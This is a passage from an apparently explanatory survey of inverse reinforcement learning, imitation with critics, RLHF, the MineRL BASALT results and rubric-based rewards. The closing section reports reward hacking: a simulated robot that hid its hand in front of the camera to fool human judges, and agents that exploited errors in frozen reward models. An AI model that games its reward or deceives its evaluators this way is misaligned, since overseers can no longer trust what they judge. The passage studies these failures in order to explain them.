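Christiano also writes that the framework can never do better than the expert, and that it reproduces every quirk that shows up in a weighted sum of the features. Both statements are right about a mixture that matches the expert's totals, but they don't hold for a single policy that a person selects from the list. In the lane example, if only the right lane has any value, keeping right earns 1 and the expert earns 0.6. Christiano doesn't think mimicry has to stop at the human level, because an expert could use AI tools while demonstrating. He thinks the bigger difficulty is that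 imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal another way.

Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* proposed replacing the support vector machine with a neural network, which could find differences that no programmer had listed as features. Researchers later built adversarial methods on this principle. A more powerful classifier reduces the dependence on hand-picked features, but it can also detect many more differences unrelated to the task.

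## Inferring a reward from noisy experts and with trained critics

As the lane example showed, a learner can match an expert's totals and still behave differently. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an extreme example, in which a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, on which it circles the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) solves this problem by choosing, from all the probability distributions over routes that match the driver's totals, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no assumptions about the routes beyond the totals.

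### Probability that rises with reward

When each action has a certain outcome, the distribution with the highest entropy always has the same form:

P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z

Here f is the list of the route's feature totals, θ the list of weights, and θ·f the route's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible routes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, or about 2.7.

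The table works this out for three routes with invented numbers. Each minute of driving and each left turn has a weight of −0.5.

| Route | Minutes | Left turns | Reward | exp(reward), relative to route A | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −6 | 1 | 45% |
| B | 12 | 0 | −6 | 1 | 45% |
| C | 14 | 1 | −7.5 | 0.22 | 10% |

To learn the weights, the program compares the model's average totals with the driver's and adjusts each weight in proportion to the difference. Suppose the driver takes route A on 60% of trips, B on 30% and C on 10%. The driver's trips then average 11.0 minutes and 1.3 left turns, while the model's trips average 11.3 minutes and 1.0 left turns. The averages match once the weights reach about −0.48 for a minute and −0.14 for a left turn. These weights imply that the driver dislikes a left turn about as much as 17 extra seconds of driving.

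The formula allows for a driver who sometimes takes a worse route, so imperfect driving can still produce informative weights. In the lane example, only zero weights made the driver's mix of lanes (60% right, 30% middle and 10% left) optimal. If each drive stays in one lane, the maximum-entropy weights are 1.79 for the right lane and 1.10 for the middle, relative to the left. The totals also match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's value still holds.

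A city has too many routes to list, so the program works backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from each junction. The probability of taking a turn is its share of the junction's total. A second pass, forwards from the start, gives the expected number of visits to each road. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the method is only approximate, because it assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles uncertain outcomes by measuring only the randomness in the driver's own choices.

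### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Drivers' choices look noisy when compared with a route planner's. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites a study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to commercial software. The researchers also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip. No route got more than eight votes under any of six conditions, such as rush hour or snow.

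For their main test, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They represented the road network as over 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, including its miles on each type of road and its number of hard left turns. They dropped about 30% of roughly 13,000 trips, mostly because the trips were very short, circular or noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

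| Model | Average share of the route matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The turn-by-turn model also makes better options exponentially more likely, but it compares only the turns available at one junction. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share a road before they split. The model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities may change for the return trip. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third.

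This correction raised matched distance by about one percentage point, while learning the drivers' preferences at all raised it by more than five. The correction made a larger difference to the probabilities. The maximum-entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did, on a geometric average. That matters for a navigation system that has to guess where a driver is going. However, all the trips came from the same drivers and city, so the test doesn't show how well the weights would transfer to other drivers or cities.

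### Replacing the features with a critic

Ziebart and colleagues still had to choose the 22 features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed this step by allowing the reward to be any function of the state and action. But with no restriction on the reward, the learner has to take each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does in the recordings. A few recordings of a complex task omit most situations, so a learner that matched them exactly could never enter those situations.

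Their method, GAIL, uses a trained classifier, or *critic*, to make the comparison less strict. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the critic to distinguish these from the expert's. Its output D is the probability that an action came from the learner.
3. Use RL to change the policy slightly, with −log D as the reward for each action.

If the critic gives an action a 90% chance of being the learner's, the action earns 0.11. At 50% it earns 0.69, and at 10% it earns 2.30. The learner therefore earns the most by choosing actions that the critic attributes to the expert. Because RL counts later rewards too, the learner also learns to avoid actions that lead to situations where its behavior would be easy to tell from the expert's.

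Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts trained by RL on each task's true reward. They compared it with behavioural cloning and with two methods based on weighted features, one in the style of Abbeel and Ng and one in the style of Syed and Schapire. On a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert 100%, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% on the harder tasks, however few demonstrations it had. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never passed 60%. Both feature-based methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot called Ant. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on only one task, moving a simple arm to a target.

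Although GAIL needed less expert data, it needed about as many interactions with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce that number. Training can also be unstable because the reward changes whenever the critic does. They limit the size of each policy change to keep noise from ruining the policy. The critic can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with the task, as in Christiano's example of the human who collects stars.

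GAIL also doesn't produce a reusable reward. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best critic outputs 50% everywhere, so every action the expert might take gets a reward of 0.69. That critic would give a new learner almost no guidance. The weights in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm go to zero for the same reason.

### Learning to reason from expert answers

Critics can also train language models on tasks that no program can check. Expert answers to such tasks are plentiful, but they rarely include the reasoning behind them. Fine-tuning on the answers alone teaches a model what to write but little about how to work it out. In principle, training could maximise the probability of reaching the expert's answer, summed over every possible line of reasoning, but there are far too many to add up.

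*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead trains the learner with a critic. Its method, RARO, appeared at ICML in 2026. The learner reasons before it answers, and the critic receives only the answer. At first the critic judged one answer at a time, as in GAIL, but as the learner improved, the critic's verdicts became random and made training unstable.

In the final version, the critic sees the expert's answer and the learner's side by side, without labels, and either guesses which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 point for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. In one setting that worked well, the critic earned 0.55 for a tie, so it scores higher on average by declaring a tie whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 55%. The learner earns 1 point if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and a smaller fixed amount, such as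 0.6, for a tie. Two equally good answers therefore produce a steady reward instead of a random one.

One language model plays both roles, which saves memory and lets each role benefit from training in the other. The critic reasons before it decides. The program stores all past answers and mixes some into the critic's training so that it doesn't forget how to recognise old mistakes.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), solving general mathematics problems (DeepMath), and writing poems to a prompt. They compared RARO with fine-tuning on the expert answers and, where possible, with RL that used a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For poems, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's.

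| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Wins against expert poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from training with a verifier on Countdown, but only 60% on DeepMath. The difference makes sense because anyone can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, while checking a mathematics answer may require solving the problem. The model trained with RARO also learned to try a combination and backtrack when the result was too high. Its Countdown score rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with a limit of 4,096, while the fine-tuned model scored 40.7% at every limit.

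The mathematics results are weaker evidence about tasks without a verifier than they seem. The critic sees the expert's answer and can call a tie if the other answer agrees with it, so it may have learned to do much of what an answer key does. Poetry is a fairer test. RARO's poems beat the expert's about four times as often as the fine-tuned model's did, but the expert's poem still did at least as well in three out of four comparisons. A single language model judged the poems, and the critic, which is also a language model, may partly share its taste. A panel of human readers would provide better evidence.

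Removing any one part of the method lowered the 1.5B model's DeepMath score from 41.3%. The score fell to 35.4% without the stored answers and to 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, both about the same as fine-tuning (35.7%). Judging answers one at a time gave 36.9%, and removing the tie option gave 38.6%. Using separate models for the two roles gave 39.4%, which is within the margin of error of the full method.

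The critic remained useful after training, unlike a GAIL critic that can no longer tell the learner's output from the expert's. When the 1.5B model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose one through a knockout tournament, the score rose to 53.6%.

### Rewards for the reasoning itself

Some demonstrations include the expert's reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses these demonstrations to train a critic that can score the steps as well as the result. A critic that only separated expert from learner could succeed by recognising the expert's writing style, so the researchers count the learner's attempts as good examples if they reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer and expert solutions with deliberately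 inserted errors.

The table gives the share of questions answered correctly after fine-tuning and after RL on the learned reward, in that order. The critic here scored each solution once, at the end. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, while MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects and MedReason covers clinical cases.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.1%, 85.8% | 66.6%, 80.6% | 76.6%, 90.4% |
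| MMLU-Pro | 48.1%, 48.5% | 47.2%, 43.3% | 53.9%, 55.6% |
| MedReason | 65.4%, 67.1% | 79.5%, 77.6% | 67.4%, 68.9% |

The learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but only the arithmetic gains were clearly larger than the margin of error. On the other two tests, Llama did worse with the learned reward than with fine-tuning. As in RARO's mathematics tasks, the expert's final answer also served as a kind of answer key.

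More detailed scoring made training less reliable. When the critic scored every token, Qwen2.5-7B got only 38.4% on GSM8K, far below fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. But detailed scores were better for finding errors. To test this, they changed one number or operation in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the critic's score. With Llama as the critic, the sharpest drop came within one token of the change in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance.

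The critics could also be reused to rank solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, and critics trained on other tests or with other models helped in all 18 combinations tested. This may be because the good examples include the learner's own successes, so the critic must learn something about correctness.

### Goals and biases cannot be separated by observation alone

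All of these methods treat the expert's behaviour as good, apart from some random noise. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, assumes that mistakes are less likely the more reward they lose. But people also repeat the same mistakes. If a driver takes a slow road on 80% of trips because nobody has told them about a faster one, the inferred reward will favour the slow road, and data from more trips will only strengthen that inference.

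A natural response is to infer the expert's biases along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation is enough to do this. They split a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose a driver often misses an exit and gets home ten minutes late. At least four explanations fit:

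- The driver wants to get home quickly but is forgetful.
- The driver has no goals and drives this way regardless of the reward.
- The driver plans perfectly and values doing exactly what they do.
- The driver wants to get home late and is bad at it in exactly the opposite way.

Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. These explanations, each pairing a reward with a planner, make identical predictions, so an observer can't tell them apart even by knowing what the driver would do in every situation. But a machine built to help the driver should act very differently depending on which reward is correct. For any policy the machine adopts, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

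Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. The second and third explanations need only the observed policy and a few extra lines of code. The fourth is the first with two signs reversed, so it is almost exactly as simple. A realistic explanation has to specify each bias in detail, which takes more code. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simplicity therefore favours the empty explanations and can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

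The researchers prove the argument about opposite goals, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are much longer, and support this with evidence such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. The result matters for a learner that is supposed to do what the expert wanted, but not for one that only copies the expert, since all the explanations predict the same behaviour.

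Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people want or how rational they are that it can't get from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally. Even the weak assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random rules out a driver with empty or opposite goals. But it doesn't rule out the third explanation, that the driver values exactly what they do, because such a driver always succeeds.

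### When the assumption about the expert is wrong

Inferring a reward requires some assumption about how the expert behaves, and some errors in that assumption do serious damage. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate analyse which errors do so for the standard models of an expert. They find that a model in which worse mistakes are exponentially rarer can be robust to a wrong guess about how noisy the expert is, but that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

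A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward. In an invented example, an expert chooses between a benefit worth 1 now and a benefit worth 2 ten steps later. With the expert's discount factor of 0.9, the later benefit is currently worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the expert takes the immediate one. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 infers that the later benefit is worth less than about 1.11 when it arrives, instead of 2. It attributes the expert's impatience to a smaller reward, so a more patient machine trained on that reward would undervalue the later benefit.

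### Keeping every reward that fits several imperfect experts

Instead of modeling an expert's mistakes in detail, a method can assume a limit on how much reward those mistakes lose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from several experts, each with a declared limit. They keep only the rewards under which every expert falls short of the best policy by no more than that expert's limit, and call these rewards the *feasible reward set*.

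Suppose that only time in the right and middle lanes matters, the two weights add up to 1, and each driver may fall at most 0.25 short of the best policy. The first driver spends half the time in each lane and so earns 0.5 whatever the weights are. If the right lane's weight is 0.9, the best policy earns 0.9, so this driver falls 0.4 short and the program rejects that reward. The first driver's behaviour allows any right-lane weight from 0.25 to 0.75. A second driver who always keeps right raises the lower end to 0.375, because below that, keeping to the middle would earn over 0.25 more.

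The remaining range includes 0.5, which makes both lanes equally good and so gives the learner no basis for choosing between them. The method therefore also uses a policy known to be poor, and selects the reward in the set under which the experts outperform that policy by the most. If the poor policy always keeps to the middle lane, the method selects a right-lane weight of 0.75.

Kim and colleagues prove that this approach can recover a suitable reward even if no expert is close to optimal, provided that the experts' behaviour is varied enough. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each expert knew about only one portal. The error measures how far the truly best policy falls short under the learned reward. As the number of experts grew from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted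 one reward to all the experts' behaviour and most of them ignored any given portal.

A test on a language model gave a similar result. Each of five experts could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made dummy calls to the rest. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. The average was 70% for their method and 32% for maximum entropy. Giving every answer the same score would count as 50%. The frequent dummy calls had skewed the maximum-entropy model's scores.

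Both tests suit the new method, since the experts' errors are systematic and differ between experts. The method also depends on the declared limits, because a limit that is too strict may exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the limit is a normative assumption. It is easier to state than a full theory of human bias, but observation alone can't confirm it.

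### Learning from records alone

Offline inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from existing records alone, so it suits hospitals and classrooms, where learning by trial and error may be unsafe or unethical.

Kim and colleagues used an offline version of their method for the language-model test. It trains one network to estimate rewards and another to estimate the value of each state, and penalises them when their estimates break an expert's limit or contradict each other. It can check for contradictions only on recorded actions. The records don't include the outcomes of treatments that no doctor tried, so the learned reward is least reliable for those treatments.

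Another offline method, energy-based distribution matching, adds a term to behavioural cloning that encourages the policy to stay in situations like the expert's. The program calculates this term from the policy network itself, so it never has to run the policy. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, this method produced the successful policy in the classroom trial of a probability tutor described earlier.

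*Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) deals with bad decisions and changing goals in records from 244 users of that tutor. Its program, HALIDE, divides each student's record into stretches, groups them by strategy, and learns a policy for each group. It then infers a higher-level reward from the result and uses that reward to divide the records again.

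Within each group, a decision with quality score z gets the weight 1 / (1 + exp(−αz)), where α controls how much quality matters. With α = 1, a score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12, so the better decision counts about seven times as much. The poor decision still contributes a little, so the program can use the records of students who learned less. Only 94 of the 244 records qualified as expert by the researchers' measure of learning gain.

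Islam and colleagues trained HALIDE on data from earlier semesters and tested how well it predicted students' choices in a later one. It beat seven other methods. But a program can predict students' choices well without identifying which ones would help them learn, so only a trial with students could show whether HALIDE's policies teach better.

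## Learning from an expert's judgements

The methods so far start from recordings of somebody doing the task. A learner can also infer a reward from people's choices between two attempts. This is useful when nobody can demonstrate the task, such as a backflip with a simulated one-legged robot, because almost anybody can still pick the better attempt.

### Turning choices into a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players with this loop:

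1. Run the current policy, which at first acts at random, and cut clips of one or two seconds from its rollouts.
2. Show a person two clips. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
3. Train a reward model, a neural network that scores each moment, so that the preferred clips get higher totals.
4. Improve the policy by RL, using the model's scores as the reward.
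5. Return to step 1 with the new policy and ask for more comparisons, less often as training goes on.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the clips' total scores are r₁ and r₂, then

P(first clip preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Suppose two clips have total scores of 2 and 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the chance that a person prefers the first clip is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. If the person picks the first clip, the log loss is 0.31. If the person picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

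People sometimes press the wrong key. When the scores are 10 points apart, the formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single slip would distort the model badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the chance of any choice at 5% or more.

A harder problem is that the formula measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer a clip in which a car signals before turning, but only 75 in 100 prefer one with a safer following distance, because distance is hard to judge on video. The fitted gap is log(99), or 4.6 points, for signalling and log(3), or 1.1 points, for distance. A learner trained on these scores would give up a good deal of safety to signal properly. The encyclopedia article *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* cites a proof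 that fitting comparisons recovers the reward when it is a weighted sum of features, but the proof assumes that people choose according to the formula applied to their true reward, which they don't do in this example.

### The backflip

The one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour while the policy trained for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this backflip with one learned from a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand. That formula rewarded backward rotation, and more so when the robot was high off the ground, but the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

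The test was informal, since the researchers both supplied the comparisons and judged elegance. Still, an hour of comparing clips worked at least as well as two hours of programming, and someone who can't program could have compared the clips.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to the performance of RL on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually between half as useful and just as useful as those from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. On one task, human comparisons were more useful because the researchers had told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

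Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, the learner never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the learner beat an agent trained by a similar RL method on the game's own score.

The researchers chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people gave them more consistently. Longer clips give the learner more information but take longer to watch, while viewers have to work out what is happening in very short ones. Choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagreed worsened performance on some tasks.

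### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons help little until the learner does something worth comparing. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders and dodge a skull to reach a key. A beginner acting at random mostly fails, so the judge has little basis for preferring one attempt to another. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) also estimates that comparisons give a learner only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

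They therefore first trained a policy to imitate an expert's demonstrations, then improved it with a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program that could see the game's score made the comparisons, so they could run many more experiments than human judges could have supported.

Demonstrations helped most in games where the first success was hard to find. Without them, the learner made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which both require a lot of exploration. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, gave much of the benefit. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator played poorly.

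About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the learner to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and in two games it did better than the demonstrator. The main exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the cloned policy worse unless the program also treated every demonstration clip as better than the learner's early attempts.

Real people were clearly worse judges than the program in three games. They tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. But the reward model then gave those places high scores, and the agent got stuck there repeating itself. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations guide exploration better than generous judging.

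### From video clips to written answers

The same loop works on text. As *GPT 2 preference learning* recounts, Ziegler and colleagues used human ratings in 2019 to train the language model GPT-2 towards qualities such as descriptiveness, for which it would be hard to write a rule, and Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) then combined comparisons with example answers, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done with games. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is now a standard stage in training chatbots, and usually goes like this:

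1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers.
2. Have the model write two or more answers to the same question, and ask people which is best.
3. Train a reward model on those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Train the language model by RL to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from the model of step 1.

The method suits language models unusually well. They can already write decent answers before anyone has judged their output, so the exploration problem of Montezuma's Revenge hardly arises. Nobody has a formula for measuring how clear an explanation is, but an expert can compare two explanations faster than they can write a good one.

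The penalty in step 4 keeps the model near the kind of text that the judges have seen. A common form is

reward = score − β × log(new probability / old probability)

where the probabilities are those that the model gives the whole answer now and gave it before RL. Suppose β is 0.5 and the model has become eight times as likely to give a certain answer. The penalty is 0.5 × log(8), or about 1.04 points. Under this rule the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. One extra point therefore makes an answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the others. With β at 0.1, the factor would be about 22,000, and the model would write almost nothing but the reward model's favourites, including its mistakes. *Direct preference optimisation*, a variant from 2023, uses the same relation to train the language model on the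 comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

### Building a house without a score

In Atari, researchers could always check the result against the true score. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 had no such score. Teams had to train Minecraft agents to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen animals in a village, and build a village house. The organisers supplied written descriptions and human demonstrations but no reward, and teams could use any method. Human judges watched videos of two agents at the same task and chose the better one, and a rating system like those used for chess players turned thousands of these choices into scores.

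Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the three best teams in the first year finished close together with quite different methods:

- KAIROS wrote scripts for most subtasks, trained a classifier on about 82,000 labelled images to decide when to run each script, and cloned human players for walking around.
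- Obsidian used an inverse RL method called IQ-Learn, with a memory that helped the agent to stay beside its waterfall instead of wandering off.
- NotYourRL built a reward model on top of imitation, as Ibarz and colleagues had.

NotYourRL's reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, yet training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team submitted the imitation policy alone. The team had run out of time to collect human choices, so it used a program that ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. A model can get most of those pairs right by recognising clumsy movement, without learning what a good waterfall looks like. As with the chip layouts, agreement with the preferred choices was a poor predictor of how well the reward would train a policy.

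In the second year, teams could start from VPT, a model OpenAI trained to imitate players in Minecraft videos. The table gives some of the scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). The scores are relative, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
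| Better of two human experts | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

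GoUp won with another mixture of scripts and learned parts, such as a detector for animals. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the moment most like the current one and copied what the human did next. KAIROS dropped the approach that had won in 2021. Both it and KABasalt learned from human comparisons, and neither did better than plain cloning. The organisers still gave both teams research prizes for using human feedback as the competition intended.

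These results show that a competent script is hard to beat when a person can describe the steps in code. They are not a fair test of learning from comparisons. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, each team had at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on one modest graphics card for all four tasks, and KABasalt spent much of its effort dealing with incompatible software.

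Judges in the competitions called 80% of pairs a draw in 2021 and between 27% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from a small pool of contractors to crowd workers, who had to justify each choice in writing. Milani and colleagues found these reasons very useful for weeding out careless answers.

More recent progress on these tasks has come from demonstrations. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used videos of people playing to train one network to generate video of what an expert would do next. A second network learned from scratch, by trying to follow that video, which keys and mouse movements produce its frames. After five hours of play, their agent had the highest success rate of the methods they compared at finding caves and making waterfalls. It had no reward, no human judgements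 and no record of the players' key presses. Success rates don't measure whether a waterfall is beautiful, though, which was part of the original task.

### Rubrics and success labels

A *rubric* lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, so it shows the reasons for a judgement, which a bare choice between two answers doesn't. An expert writes the rubric, or a model writes it from an expert's answer, and a language model then checks each answer against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form, in which each criterion has a weight, negative for things an answer should avoid, and the language model marks each criterion as met or not.

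A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for urging immediate care if the pain spreads to the arm, 3 for asking about current medicines, 2 for plain language, and −4 for naming a dose without knowing the patient's history. An answer that urges immediate care in plain language but also names a dose gets 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 of the 10 available points, or a reward of 0.3. Choosing the weights brings back some of the difficulty of writing a reward by hand, but the criteria can cover things that no ordinary program could check.

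In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared RL on rubrics with RL on a model's overall rating of each answer. Their best rubric-based version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so the larger gain may partly reflect training to satisfy checklists. The science test is more independent evidence, and the gain there was small. Rubrics also helped small judge models agree better with human preferences, which makes judging cheaper.

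*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers by them. Both are rewarded when the verdict agrees with a recorded preference between two answers. The rubric is then an inferred explanation of people's choices, and its advantage over an ordinary reward model is that a person can read it and object.

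Robot developers often use a simpler judgement, labelling each whole attempt as a success or a failure, as Physical Intelligence did in training its robot model π\*0.6. Such a label is quick to give and hard to misunderstand. But if a robot takes 3,000 actions and fails to fold a shirt, the label doesn't show which action crumpled the sleeve. The learner therefore needs many labelled attempts, or a second model that estimates at each moment how likely the attempt is to succeed.

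### How a learner exploits its judge

A reward model, like a hand-written reward, gives high scores to some bad behaviour, and RL finds whatever scores well. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person comparing clips. The reward model had learned people's judgements correctly, but those judgements were wrong. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that people could see depth.

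In other cases the error is in the reward model rather than the people's judgements. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward climbed while their game score collapsed, because they had found situations where the model predicted too much reward. The original agents had been less able to exploit such errors, since people or the scoring program kept comparing their newest clips, and clips that exploited an error were soon judged worse.

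When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up endless identical rallies. This is a version of the problem with cloned policies, since the reward model has to score situations that its training data never covered. The fix, similar to DAgger's, is to ask the expert about the situations the learner currently reaches.

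A judge that is rarely wrong can still reward mostly wrong answers if the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so five-sixths of the rewarded answers are wrong. RL then makes those errors more common. Wrongly rejecting half the correct answers would slow learning, but that alone wouldn't reward any wrong answers. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge because it combines these two kinds of error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* counts them separately, using the majority vote of a panel of judges as the reference.

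The choice of judge affects the policy that the learner ends up with. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubrics fixed, changed only the model that applied them, and found meaningful differences between the trained policies. It also cites Verga and colleagues, who found that a panel of smaller models judged better than one large model and was less biased towards any one family of models.

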